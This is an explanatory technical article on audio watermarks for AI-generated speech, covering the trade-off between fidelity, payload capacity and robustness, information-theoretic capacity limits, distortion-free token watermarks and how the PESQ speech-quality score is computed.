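# Measuring the trade-off between fidelity, capacity and robustness in audio watermarks for generative models

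## Watermarks in generated speech and the three quantities that compete

An audio watermark is a faint signal mixed into a recording that listeners should not notice but matching software should be able to detect later. Digital watermarks date from the early 1990s, when rights holders wanted to trace copies of music and film. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) attributes the field's revival this decade largely to generative models. A company that sells synthetic voices can mark every sentence its models produce, and a journalist or a bank can then check a suspicious clip without judging it by ear.

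Companies have started to watermark generated audio on a large scale. In June 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to speech generated by its free users. According to its *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the company planned to extend the watermark to all its audio products during July. In August, Shulman (2026), chief executive of the music generator Suno, promised in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* to watermark its songs "in the coming weeks". Both companies describe the watermarks as inaudible and hard to remove, but neither Shulman nor Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, gives any measurements.

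Three properties need measuring. *Fidelity* is how close the watermarked audio sounds to the *host*, the audio before watermarking. A watermark is *imperceptible* if nobody can hear it. *Capacity* is how many bits the watermark can carry, per clip or per second, and the message it carries is the *payload*. *Robustness* is how reliably a detector still finds or reads the watermark after someone changes the audio. Any such change counts as an *attack*, whether it is a routine MP3 export or a deliberate attempt to remove the watermark. Fernandez draws the three properties as the corners of a triangle because improving one usually worsens another.

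### One clip, from embedder to detector

A three-second sentence from a text-to-speech model, stored at a sample rate of 16 kHz, consists of 48,000 numbers. It can represent frequencies up to 8 kHz, half the sample rate. The model's operator might want to attach a 16-bit payload, which is enough to tell 65,536 customers or model versions apart.

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a watermarking system built for speech. A neural network called the embedder takes in the host and the payload and outputs a second waveform of the same length. This waveform is the watermark, and the operator adds it to the host sample by sample. Multiplying the watermark by a constant before the addition makes it stronger or weaker.

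After the operator releases the clip, someone might save it as an MP3, trim the first half-second and add music under the rest. Fernandez describes watermarking as a communication system in which the payload is a message that the clip has to carry through a noisy channel.

AudioSeal's detector, a second network, outputs 17 numbers for every sample of the clip: the probability that a watermark is present and an estimate of each of the 16 payload bits. The software averages the probabilities over the clip and flags the clip if the average passes a threshold, 0.5 by default. It then averages the bit estimates over the samples that looked watermarked and picks the payload in use that differs from the result in the fewest bits.

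Lowering the detection threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also raises the *false-positive rate*, the share of unmarked clips that the detector flags. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that handles a billion clips a day. A false-positive rate of one in a thousand would leave about a million clips to review by hand every day.

Many watermarking systems only decode bits and give no separate score for whether a watermark is present. An operator can still test for a watermark by embedding a message fixed in advance and counting how many decoded bits match it. Unmarked audio should match about half the bits by chance. With a 16-bit message, 15 or more bits match by chance in roughly one case in 3,900, and 14 or more in about one in 480. To keep false alarms to at most one in a thousand, the operator must require at least 15 matches. This calculation assumes that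 the decoder outputs independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, on unmarked audio. San Roman and colleagues warn that decoders trained without unmarked audio may not behave this way, and that the error depends on which message the operator chose.

AudioSeal is a *post-hoc* watermark, meaning that it is added to speech that already exists. With an *in-generation* watermark, the generative model or its vocoder produces the mark along with the audio. (The vocoder is the last stage of many speech generators and turns a description of the sound's frequencies into a waveform.) At the start of 2025, Fernandez found few in-generation watermarks for audio. In one of them, Juvela and Wang trained a vocoder together with a detector so that the vocoder produced marked speech. Marking during generation adds no processing time, and if the mark is in the model's weights, the developer can release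 the model openly without giving users a setting that turns the mark off. But it complicates measurement, because there may be no unmarked version of the same clip for comparison.

### Four systems

Later comparisons repeatedly include AudioSeal and three other post-hoc systems. The other three work on a *spectrogram* instead of the raw waveform. To make one, software cuts the audio into short overlapping frames and computes how much of each frequency every frame contains. The usual method is the short-time Fourier transform, which gives each frequency in each frame a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where it is in its cycle). Frames typically last 46 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 12 milliseconds.

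WavMark, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), adds its message to the spectrogram of each one-second segment. Some of the bits form a fixed pattern, and the decoder moves through the audio in steps of a twentieth of a second until it finds that pattern. Timbre, described in *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (2023), changes only the spectrogram's magnitudes and repeats the same message in every frame. It was designed so that the mark would pass from a speaker's recordings into any voice clone trained on them. SilentCipher, by Singh, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), also changes the magnitudes, but only in the lower half of the frequency range. It can only remove energy from the host audio, and the user sets in advance how much quieter than the host the watermark must be.

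| System | Embeds in | Sample rate | Message in its own paper | Rate in Özer and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | waveform | 16 kHz | 16 bits | 5.33 bits per second |
| WavMark | spectrogram | 16 kHz | 32 bits in each second, 10 of them the locating pattern | 5.28 bits per second |
| Timbre | spectrogram magnitudes | 22.05 kHz | 10 bits | 5.00 bits per second |
| SilentCipher | spectrogram magnitudes | 16 or 44.1 kHz | 32 or 40 bits | 5.33 bits per second |

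The last column comes from a benchmark by Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*. They held capacity roughly equal to compare the systems on the other two properties. (Three of the benchmark's authors also built SilentCipher.) In these tests, WavMark ran at about a sixth of its advertised rate, and Timbre carried a message three times as long as its default. A published payload is a setting the developers chose, not necessarily the most the system can carry.

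### The measures

Engineers state the strength of a watermark in *decibels* (dB). This is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two powers, so 10 dB means a factor of 10, 20 dB a factor of 100, and 3 dB very nearly a factor of 2. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, the size of the waveform's swings, so doubling the amplitude multiplies the power by four, or about 6 dB.

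The *signal-to-noise ratio*, or SNR, treats the watermark as noise:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀ (power of the host / power of the change)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means better fidelity. A common variant, scale-invariant SNR (SI-SNR), ignores differences in overall volume. For example, reducing a clip's amplitude by 10 per cent gives a mediocre plain SNR of 20 dB, even though the clip is undamaged. San Roman and colleagues report an SI-SNR of 26.00 dB for AudioSeal and 38.25 dB for WavMark, which means that the change has about 1/400 of the power of the speech for AudioSeal and about 1/6,700 for WavMark.

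A listener may still prefer the larger change. In the same comparison, AudioSeal did better on PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a program that predicts how listeners would rate the audio, scoring 4.47 against 4.30. A loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in frequency, so a strong watermark that follows the contours of the speech can be harder to hear than a weak one placed where the speech is quiet. Singh and colleagues came to the same view after hearing artefacts in high-SNR watermarks.

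For this reason, fidelity must also be measured in ways that account for hearing. The most direct measure is the *mean opinion score* (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Listening panels take time and tend to be small (the one for Timbre had ten people), so most papers rely on software measures, which are of two kinds.

A *full-reference* metric compares the watermarked clip with a clean reference, normally the host. PESQ and STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) are two examples, and the STOI score should rise with how much of the speech a listener would understand. ViSQOL compares spectrograms and reports MOS-LQO, a score computed without listeners on a scale like that of a listening test. Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) is a distance between the smoothed spectra of two recordings, and lower is better.

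The "mel" in that name is a scale of pitch. The ear distinguishes low frequencies more finely than high ones, so the mel scale gives low frequencies more space. By one common formula, the step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while the step from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz covers about 20.

A *no-reference* metric predicts quality from the tested clip alone. DNSMOS and NISQA are the usual ones for speech. They can score a clip that has no host, but they can't detect when a clip that sounds good differs from what the speaker or the model originally produced.

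Robustness has simpler units. *Bit accuracy* is the share of payload bits that the decoder gets right, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Some papers report its complement, the bit error rate. *Message accuracy* is the share of clips in which every bit is right, and it can be much lower than bit accuracy. If errors were independent, a bit accuracy of 95 per cent on a 16-bit payload would give a message accuracy of only 44 per cent. On unattacked clips, Özer and colleagues measured a bit accuracy of 99.7 per cent and a message accuracy of 96.2 per cent for AudioSeal, slightly above the 95.3 per cent message accuracy that independent errors would give. Message accuracy is usually the more useful measure for identifying which customer made a clip, unless the system adds error correction or matches against a short list of known payloads.

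### Why gains in one cost another

Suppose the watermark on the three-second clip is 40 dB below the host, the 16 payload bits share its power equally, and an attack adds a fixed amount of noise. Doubling the watermark's amplitude raises its power by 6 dB, so each bit is 6 dB stronger relative to the noise and the detector makes fewer mistakes. It also lowers the SNR between host and watermark from 40 to 34 dB.

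If the payload doubles from 16 to 32 bits at the same amplitude, each bit gets half the power, a loss of 3 dB, and errors increase. The operator can recover the 3 dB by doubling the watermark's total power, which lowers the SNR by 3 dB. Doubling the clip length would also recover it, but would return the system to its original number of bits per second. This calculation is simplified, since neural embedders do not give each bit a separate share of the power. Capacity theory addresses how far coding can improve on this result.

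Real systems show the same pull. SilentCipher repeats its message for as long as the clip lasts, and in Singh and colleagues' tests its average decoding accuracy under attack rose from 98.93 per cent on six-second clips to 99.82 per cent on clips of 24 seconds. Chen and colleagues trained WavMark at three capacities:

| Bits per second | SNR | Average bit error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.65 dB | 0.08% |
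| 9 | 31.24 dB | 0.12% |
| 32 | 38.55 dB | 2.35% |

Moving up to 32 bits comes with roughly twenty times as many errors. The longer message may not account for all of the increase, because the 2-bit and 9-bit versions were also allowed to be louder, and the SNR column shows that they were.

Neural codecs sharpen the conflict between fidelity and robustness. A *neural codec*, such as EnCodec or Descript Audio Codec, is a neural network that compresses audio and rebuilds it. Özer and colleagues point out that a good codec discards whatever people cannot hear, which includes an imperceptible watermark. They expect that a perfect codec would remove even a perfect watermark of this kind. No current codec or watermark is perfect, but the argument suggests that some attacks will do more damage to quieter watermarks.

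A figure for fidelity, capacity or robustness means little without its *operating point*, the watermark strength, payload and detection threshold at which it was measured. Even a careful benchmark can change more than one thing at a time. When Özer and colleagues retrained SilentCipher on their harsher attacks, its message accuracy on speech under those attacks rose from 62 to 80 per cent. That training should help by itself, but they had also deliberately let the watermark get louder, and the SI-SNR fell from 49 to 32 dB.

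## How much fidelity, capacity and robustness can be had at once

When a quieter watermark is decoded with more errors, the cause may be a poor design or a limit on every design. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noise, can separate the two in idealised cases by giving the maximum payload for a given fidelity and amount of damage. For speech, that maximum can be hundreds of times what tested systems carry, though part of the difference comes from the idealisation.

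### The watermarking game

*Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) treats watermarking as a game between an embedder and an attacker. *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* (Cohen and Lapidoth) solves a strict version of this game exactly for a simple kind of host signal.

In their version, the embedder receives a host of n samples, a message, and a secret key that it shares with the decoder. It may change the host by at most D1, measured as the average squared change per sample. The attacker knows how the embedder and decoder work but does not know the key, and may change the result by at most D2. The decoder then has to recover the message from the attacked audio and the key, without seeing the host. If u is the host, x the watermarked audio and y the attacked audio, the two limits are:

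(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − uᵢ)² ≤ D1 and (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² ≤ D2

A small D1 means high fidelity, and a large D2 means the watermark must survive a lot of damage. Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per sample, at which the decoder's chance of error approaches zero as clips get longer, whatever the attacker does within D2. The embedder and decoder are designed first, and the attacker then responds to that design. This capacity is guaranteed against the worst attack within D2, whereas a benchmark covers only the attacks on its list.

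### Costa's formula and a worked example

The simplest attacker adds noise without looking at the audio. If the host's samples are independent draws from a bell curve (a *Gaussian* host), the capacity against this attacker is:

C = ½ log₂(1 + D1/D2) bits per sample

Costa (1983) derived the formula in *Writing on dirty paper* for a radio-like channel with interference that the sender knows and the receiver doesn't. In watermarking, the host is the interference. Its power does not appear in the formula, even though the host is usually hundreds of times stronger than the watermark.

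A toy scheme shows how this can happen. To hide one bit in one sample, the embedder moves the sample to the nearest even whole number for a 0 and to the nearest odd one for a 1. The decoder rounds the received value and checks whether it is even or odd. It works without the original value, and the embedder never moves the sample by more than one, however large the sample is. Optimal schemes do something similar with whole clips. Each message has a large set of codewords, and the embedder picks one from the message's set that suits the host. The decoder finds the nearest codeword across all the sets and reports its message.

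Suppose the watermark is 25 dB below the speech, close to the level San Roman and colleagues measured for AudioSeal, and the attacker adds noise 20 dB below the speech. With the speech power set to 1, D1 is 0.00316 and D2 is 0.01, so D1/D2 = 0.316. The capacity is ½ log₂(1.316), or about 0.2 bits per sample. At 16,000 samples per second, this is about 3,200 bits per second, or more than a thousand characters of text in a three-second clip. If the embedder instead added a fixed pattern for each message, regardless of the speech, the speech would act as extra noise and limit the capacity to about 36 bits per second.

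The ceiling moves quickly with the operating point. The table gives it in bits per second at 16 kHz, by Costa's formula:

| Watermark level | Noise 10 dB below speech | Noise 20 dB below | Noise 30 dB below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dB below speech | 359 | 3,171 | 16,459 |
| 35 dB below speech | 36 | 359 | 3,171 |
| 45 dB below speech | 4 | 36 | 359 |

When the watermark is much weaker than the noise, making it 10 dB quieter reduces the capacity by about nine-tenths, and making it 3 dB quieter reduces it by about half. The trade-off is the same in the simple calculation with 16 and 32 payload bits, so better coding does not change it, though it does bring a system closer to the capacity limit.

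The table can also serve as a check on published results. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that for additive noise the formula is an upper limit for every kind of host, speech included. Suppose a paper reports a watermark 45 dB below the speech that reliably carries 30 bits per second through white noise only 10 dB below it. Something must be wrong with the measurement, or the noise was not white, or the levels varied from clip to clip. (The check needs plain SNR, not SI-SNR, because changes in volume could themselves carry bits.)

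### Attackers who do more than add noise

An attacker who looks at the audio can do more damage within the same limit. Against a Gaussian host, the best strategy is to turn the clip down slightly and then add noise. If A is the power of the watermarked audio, the attacker multiplies every sample by c = 1 − D2/A and adds noise of power c·D2. The total squared change is (1 − c)²A + c·D2, which equals D2. Turning the clip down multiplies the watermark's power by c², but the noise power falls only from D2 to c·D2, so the watermark-to-noise ratio drops from D1/D2 to c·D1/D2. Ideal lossy compression does the same thing to a Gaussian signal.

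For faint watermarks, Cohen and Lapidoth's general formula is therefore very nearly Costa's with D1/D2 multiplied by c. The exact formula also accounts for the embedder amplifying the host slightly, by the best amount, which makes the attack harder.

In the worked example c is 0.99, and the capacity only falls from 0.198 to 0.1965 bits per sample. The difference grows with the damage. If the attacker may make a change with half the power of the speech, Costa's formula gives 73 bits per second and the general formula gives 37. If the change may have as much power as the clip itself, the attacker can replace the clip with silence, so the capacity is zero, but Costa's formula still gives a positive number. Tests that only add noise are therefore a fair guide when damage is mild but optimistic when it is severe, even for attacks the theory covers.

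### Limits that hold only on average

Cohen and Lapidoth require both limits to hold for every clip. They also prove that if the limits only have to hold on average over clips, the capacity is zero.

The proof uses a crude attack that silences some clips completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Silencing a clip changes it by its full power, which is 1 in the worked example, so an attacker with an average allowance of 0.01 can silence slightly under 1 per cent of clips, chosen at random. The decoder has to guess the message in those clips, so it errs at least about 0.45 per cent of the time. Longer clips or shorter messages do not lower this minimum, as long as there are at least two possible messages. Because the error probability never approaches zero, no message rate counts as reliable.

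This is partly a matter of definition, since the decoder can still read the other 99 per cent of clips perfectly. O'Sullivan and Moulin's original game also used average limits, but its capacity was positive because the attacker had to treat each sample independently and so could not pick out whole clips to destroy (Moulin and Wang, 2004, *Capacity and Random-Coding Exponents for Channel Coding with Side Information*).

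Averages in test reports have the same weakness. If 99 watermarks are 40 dB below their hosts and one is only 10 dB below, the mean is 39.7 dB, but a listener may well hear the bad one. The theorem doesn't determine which statistic to report, but it is a good reason to report the worst clips, or a low percentile, next to every mean. For attacks, testers should also check how much each clip was damaged and whether its message survived.

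Quiet clips are a good place to look for failures. Cohen and Lapidoth consider a source that produces loud and quiet hosts equally often, with the same D1 and D2 for both. For this source, no rate above the capacity of the quiet hosts is reliable, no matter how high the capacity of the loud hosts is.

### Why speech systems carry so much less

The four systems in Özer and colleagues' benchmark ran at about 5 bits per second, and WavMark's own paper used 32. The ceiling in the worked example is 100 to 600 times higher than these rates. Some newer systems narrow the gap. *VocBulwark* (Liu, Li and Yin, 2026) embeds 100 bits per second during generation, and *Protecting Your Voice* (2025) reports up to 500, with fidelity and accuracy both dropping sharply above 600. Moulin and O'Sullivan found a similar gap in 2003, when many existing systems operated far below capacity.

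Some of the gap is because the formula measures fidelity by squared error rather than by what listeners hear. The optimal watermark for a Gaussian host resembles a steady hiss, and at 25 dB below the speech a listener would probably hear it in the pauses between words. The 3,200 bits per second therefore cannot be reached at the fidelity of AudioSeal, whose watermark has similar power but follows the speech. But loud sounds can hide changes that a squared-error limit would forbid, so it is hard to say how large the correction should be.

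The problem is worse for D2, the limit on the attacker. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond turns every peak into a trough. Nobody would notice the delay, but the difference between the original and delayed tones has four times the power of the original. An attacker allowed that much distortion could also replace the clip with silence, which would reduce the capacity to zero. Any D2 high enough to permit harmless delays therefore also permits destroying the clip. *We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection for images, where cropping and rotation move pixels instead of adding noise to them.

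Other attacks rebuild the audio from scratch. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) describes a watermark trained to survive the neural codec EnCodec. Training helped against one version, EnCodec-24k, but bit accuracy was still close to chance after EnCodec-16k. A long message is unlikely to be recovered when so little of the watermark survives.

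The maximum capacity is also lower for speech because speech is not Gaussian noise. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that, for a given power, a Gaussian host is the easiest to watermark, because it gives the attacker the least information about the original. Their contrasting example is a host whose samples are all either +1 or −1. If D1 and D2 are both 1 per cent of the host's power, the general formula gives about half a bit per sample. But an attacker can round each sample to the nearer of the two values and undo every small change. Even if the decoder knows about this attack, it can receive at most 0.08 bits per sample. Speech is far less predictable than this host, but a neural network trained on clean speech can exploit whatever regularity speech has. The extreme case is the argument that a perfect codec would remove any inaudible watermark.

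Capacity is a limit for infinitely long clips. For a one-second clip on a Gaussian channel, a standard correction for finite length lowers that limit by only about 8 per cent, if one failure in a thousand is acceptable. Trimming reduces it more. If someone may cut out any part of a clip, the embedder has to repeat the message instead of spreading it over the whole clip, and the decoder needs a way to find where each copy begins, such as WavMark's locating pattern.

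Finally, trained embedders do not use optimal codes. For one second of audio in the worked example, the code in Cohen and Lapidoth's proof for additive attacks has about 2^34,000 codewords for each message, too many for any computer to search. More practical codes round the host to a different grid for each message, as in the even-and-odd scheme, and reach capacity in several cases where the decoder has the statistics of the attack. A neural embedder learns its code during training, and that code may be poor.

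### Unused capacity in images

Petrov and colleagues tested this last explanation on images. They measured fidelity with *PSNR*, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the largest possible pixel value with the size of the change. In an image with 256 brightness levels, a PSNR of 42 dB corresponds to a typical change of about two levels.

Every message needs its own version of the image, so the number of messages cannot exceed the number of distinct images within the allowed distance of the original. For a plain grey image of 256 × 256 pixels at 40 dB, this limits capacity to roughly 600,000 bits. For other images of that size, the limit is lower by at most one bit for each of the 196,608 colour values.

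The watermarked versions must also remain distinct after an attack. Petrov and colleagues analysed cropping, rotation and a simplified form of JPEG compression, all of which are linear, meaning that each output value is a weighted sum of input values. One set of their estimates puts capacity at almost 100,000 bits even after the harshest crop. These estimates may be too high or too low, so the researchers also derived a deliberately pessimistic lower bound on capacity. At 42 dB, this bound is about 26,000 bits for the simplified JPEG, about 15,000 to 16,500 for rotation and only 904 for the harshest crop.

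Video Seal, the baseline, is an open-source image and video watermark that carries 256 bits. How much capacity it wastes depends on which of these figures one accepts. The pessimistic bound for the harshest crop is less than four times what Video Seal carries, and the analysis covers only one transformation at a time, whereas a deployed watermark has to survive many.

The experiments are more convincing than the bounds. Petrov and colleagues retrained Video Seal on a single grey image, with no attacks and small squared error as the only fidelity requirement. If the difficulty of real images and attacks were limiting the network's performance, it should have done far better in this test.

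| Method, on a grey image without attacks | Message | PSNR | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal | 512 bits | 51.45 dB | 100% |
| Video Seal | 1,024 bits | 40.10 dB | 89.63% |
| One linear layer each for embedding and decoding | 2,048 bits | 40.40 dB | 100% |
| Video Seal trained on small tiles, 64 tiles per image | 32,768 bits | 41.66 dB | 100% |
| Handcrafted code | 456,509 bits | 42.00 dB | 100% |

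At 42 dB, the handcrafted code can change each colour value by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 levels. Each value therefore carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and all 196,608 values carry 456,509 bits. A few lines of arithmetic solve the task the network failed at, so the failure must come from its architecture or training. The same method would put over 100,000 bits per second into 16-bit speech with a watermark 25 dB below the speech, but an MP3 export would erase them. In audio as in images, most of the loss in capacity comes from requiring robustness.

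To show that real images also have spare capacity, Petrov and colleagues enlarged Video Seal's embedder about 90 times and its decoder 23 times, and trained the resulting model, Chunky Seal, to carry 1,024 bits. Its PSNR was slightly better than Video Seal's (45.32 against 44.42 dB), and its average bit accuracy across the tested edits was nearly the same (99.15 against 99.31 per cent). Its LPIPS, a neural measure of visible difference where lower is better, was worse (0.0085 against 0.0019).

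Chunky Seal's message is four times as long as Video Seal's, so at similar bit accuracy it is less likely to be recovered without errors. On unedited images, Chunky Seal got 99.74 per cent of bits right and Video Seal 99.90. If errors were independent, the whole message would be correct in about 7 per cent of images for Chunky Seal and 77 per cent for Video Seal. Chunky Seal's messages therefore need error correction to be usable. At its average accuracy across edits, and under the same assumption, an ideal error-correcting code would use only about 7 per cent of the bits, so Chunky Seal seems to keep most of its fourfold gain in capacity.

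Petrov and colleagues say it is unclear what the bounds for audio would be, and their figures should not be converted into bits per second of speech. Their sanity checks are easier to apply to audio. They propose that a good method's capacity on a grey image without attacks should grow in proportion to the number of pixels and at least match that of the linear and handcrafted codes. An audio developer could train an embedder on one fixed clip without attacks and see whether doubling the clip's length doubles the number of bits it can carry. If it doesn't, the network is limiting the capacity.

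### Watermarks that leave the output distribution unchanged

An in-generation watermark can steer the random choices a generative model makes, so it doesn't have to alter a finished host. This suggests a different standard of fidelity, in which the watermarked model should produce each output with the same probability as the original model. Researchers call a watermark that meets this standard *distortion-free*.

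Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *SIMPLEMARK* that a watermark meeting a strict form of this standard has zero capacity. They work with text, which a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The strict form requires the probabilities of the next token to be exactly the original ones for every key and every message. Each token is then statistically independent of the message, so a decoder gets no information about the message from any number of tokens.

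Many watermarks described as distortion-free meet a weaker standard, under which the probabilities are unchanged on average over all possible keys. Suppose a model outputs fair coin tosses, and the embedder outputs heads if the message bit equals a secret random key bit and tails otherwise. Averaged over keys, heads and tails are still equally likely, yet anyone with the key can read a full bit from every toss. But if the operator reuses the same key bit and message, the coin always lands the same way. Kim and colleagues looked for this effect in two earlier text watermarks, ArcMark and BiMark, by sampling 10,000 outputs for each of ten prompts. The best possible test would separate marked from unmarked output with an advantage of 46 to 57 percentage points for ArcMark and 51 to 65 for BiMark, where zero is no better than guessing.

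The paper's own system limits how much probability the watermark may shift at each token to a budget ε. In the coin example, a budget of 0.1 allows a 60:40 coin, which carries 0.029 bits per toss, so a 16-bit payload would need at least 550 tosses. Halving a small budget cuts the rate to about a quarter. A coin is an unfavourable case, though. If the model were sampling from 1,000 equally likely tokens, shifting a tenth of the probability onto one of them would carry about half a bit.

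The way the budget is set also affects how capacity grows with length. According to *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026), a fixed budget per token lets the payload grow in proportion to the number of tokens. If the budget instead caps the total statistical difference across the output, the payload grows only with the square root of the length, so four times as many tokens carry twice as many bits.

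The zero-capacity proof does not depend on the tokens being text. It applies equally to a speech model that picks audio tokens, or to any generator with a finite set of possible outputs. But the proof concerns the output distribution, which a watermark can change drastically without being audible. For example, a speech model might have 65,536 equally natural ways to say a sentence, and the message could select one of them. For a fixed key and message, the distribution would shrink from 65,536 options to one, but the clip would carry 16 bits and still sound natural. The theorem's limit therefore matters only to an operator who wants the watermark to be statistically undetectable as well as inaudible. The limits D1 and D2 better describe post-hoc watermarks.

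An audio detector has to recover the tokens from the waveform, whereas a text detector can read them directly, so the text result leaves out a source of error. When an encoder turns the sound back into tokens, some differ from the ones the model generated, which *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) calls *retokenization mismatch*. The channel is therefore noisy even without an attack, and a rate computed from the token probabilities alone is too high. *MARC* (2026), a watermark for audio tokens that is meant to survive codecs, uses 12 bits per clip because a longer message would leave too few tokens to support each part of it.

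## Scoring speech quality with PESQ

PESQ accounts for human hearing, unlike the squared error used in capacity theory. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, published it in 2001 as recommendation P.862, for testing telephone networks. PESQ compares a degraded recording with a clean reference. Here, the degraded recording is the watermarked clip and the reference is the host.

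AudioSeal has a PESQ score of 4.47 and WavMark has 4.30. To judge whether listeners would notice this difference of 0.17, we need to know how PESQ calculates its scores and how reliable they are near the top of the scale.

### From two recordings to two disturbances

PESQ first scales both recordings to the same standard level, so a difference in volume alone does not lower the score. It then filters both to imitate the listener's equipment. Rix (2004), in *Perceptual wideband speech and audio quality measurement*, notes that the original version assumes a telephone handset.

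Next, the program lines the recordings up in time. Digital phone networks delay speech, and the delay can change during a call, so the program estimates it separately for each stretch of speech. If some intervals still match badly, it searches for a better alignment before scoring them.

The *auditory transform* estimates what the ear would receive from each recording. The program cuts the audio into frames of 32 milliseconds and adds up the power in frequency bands spaced much like the mel scale. It partly evens out steady differences in tone and slow changes in volume, since these bother listeners less than noise does. Then it converts the power in each band to loudness, counting anything too quiet to hear as zero.

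For each band in each frame, PESQ subtracts the host's loudness from the watermarked clip's. To allow for masking, it ignores differences of up to a quarter of the smaller loudness and reduces larger differences by that amount. Suppose a band has a loudness of 8 in the host and 9 in the watermarked clip. A quarter of 8 is 2, so the difference of 1 counts as zero. In a pause, where the host's loudness is close to 0, the same difference counts almost in full. This favours watermarks that get louder and quieter with the speech.

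The program totals the remaining differences in two ways. The *symmetric disturbance* treats added and missing sound alike. The *asymmetric disturbance* counts only added sound, because listeners object more to added noise than to missing speech, and only in bands where the degraded clip has at least about 2.5 times the power of the reference. SilentCipher only removes energy, so it should have almost no asymmetric disturbance. This gives it an advantage in PESQ over systems that add sound, which is fair only if listeners mind its changes less.

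Both totals give extra weight to the most disturbed moments, so a short burst of noise lowers the score more than the same amount of disturbance spread evenly over the clip.

### From disturbances to a score

The program combines the two disturbances into a raw score:

raw score = 4.5 − 0.1 · d_sym − 0.0309 · d_asym

Raw scores run from −0.5 to 4.5, according to ITU (2003), so recommendation P.862.1 adds a curve that converts them to the listeners' scale. The wideband version, P.862.2, uses a different curve:

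wideband PESQ = 0.999 + 4 / (1 + e^(3.8224 − 1.3669 · raw score))

A clip with a symmetric disturbance of 5 and an asymmetric disturbance of 10 has a raw score of 4.5 − 0.5 − 0.309 = 3.691. The exponent is then 3.8224 − 1.3669 × 3.691 = −1.223, and e^−1.223 is 0.294. The final score is 0.999 + 4/(1 + 0.294), or about 4.09.

Two identical files have no disturbance, so their raw score is 4.5 and their wideband score is 0.999 + 4/1.097 = 4.64, the highest possible. The maximum is below 5 because listening panels rarely give even clean speech full marks. In one of the listening tests in Manocha, Jin and Finkelstein (2022), *Audio Similarity is Unreliable as a Proxy for Audio Quality*, clean recordings from two datasets averaged 4.48 and 4.18. A watermarked clip can also score 4.64 if every change to its host stays below the masking allowance.

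The curve is flatter near the top than in the middle. The table adds the same amount of disturbance at each step:

| Symmetric disturbance | Asymmetric disturbance | Raw score | Narrowband mapping | Wideband mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.55 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.69 | 3.81 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 3.12 |
| 15 | 30 | 2.07 | 1.69 | 2.08 |

On the wideband scale, the first step lowers the score by 0.55 points and the next by 0.97. At the ceiling, a raw difference of 0.1 becomes about 0.04. If the AudioSeal and WavMark figures are wideband scores, they correspond to raw scores of about 4.17 and 3.93. In that case, disturbance lowered AudioSeal's raw score by 0.33 points and WavMark's by 0.57, or 1.7 times as much. These values are approximate because both figures are averages over many clips. A small gap at the top of the scale can therefore reflect a large relative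 difference in disturbance, though both disturbances may be too slight for anyone to hear.

### Several versions under one name

A paper that reports "PESQ" may mean any of several scores. *Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) compares the main versions with the wideband version that most researchers use, on the same recordings. It summarises the differences as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), a kind of average that gives large differences extra weight.

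| Version | Frequencies | Highest score | RMSE against common wideband version |
|---|---|---|---|
| P.862, raw score | about 300–3,100 Hz | 4.50 | 0.58 |
| P.862.1, narrowband | about 300–3,100 Hz | 4.55 | 0.57 |
| P.862.2, wideband | 50–7,000 Hz | 4.64 | – |
| P.862.2 with Corrigendum 2 | 50–7,000 Hz | 4.64 | 0.52 |

The last row exists because the common wideband version contains an error. ITU (2018) found that this version passed audio to the loudness model at the wrong level, exaggerated the damage and scored speech 0.8 points too low on average. Corrigendum 2 fixes this by multiplying some of the filter's coefficients by 0.251188, which makes the audio 12 dB quieter. Rix had described the wideband filter as a high-pass filter with 9 dB of extra gain, so the correction turns a 9 dB boost into a 3 dB cut. ITU (2017) had approved the same correction five months earlier, as a corrigendum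 to P.862.2, but put its publication on hold.

The excessive level raises more faint noise above the model's threshold of hearing, so the uncorrected version probably scores faint watermarks too low. The correction should move many of those scores closer to 4.64.

Few researchers have adopted the correction. The ITU published it as text for users to apply to the reference code, and Torcoli and colleagues found no public implementation that included it. They released one, a Python package called pesqc2. On their test audio, the correction changed individual scores by as much as 1.30. It hardly affected how well the scores correlated with listeners' ratings, so it matters most when comparing scores from different papers.

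These differences are much larger than the 0.17 between AudioSeal and WavMark, but they overstate the problem for watermarks. Torcoli and colleagues used a collection with many kinds of processing and quality levels, including items without speech. The corrected and uncorrected versions both give a score of 4.64 to a file that is identical to its reference, so they must disagree less about clips that are almost identical to their references. Until someone measures how much less, a score of 4.5 from one version does not show that a watermark is better than one that scored 4.4 on another.

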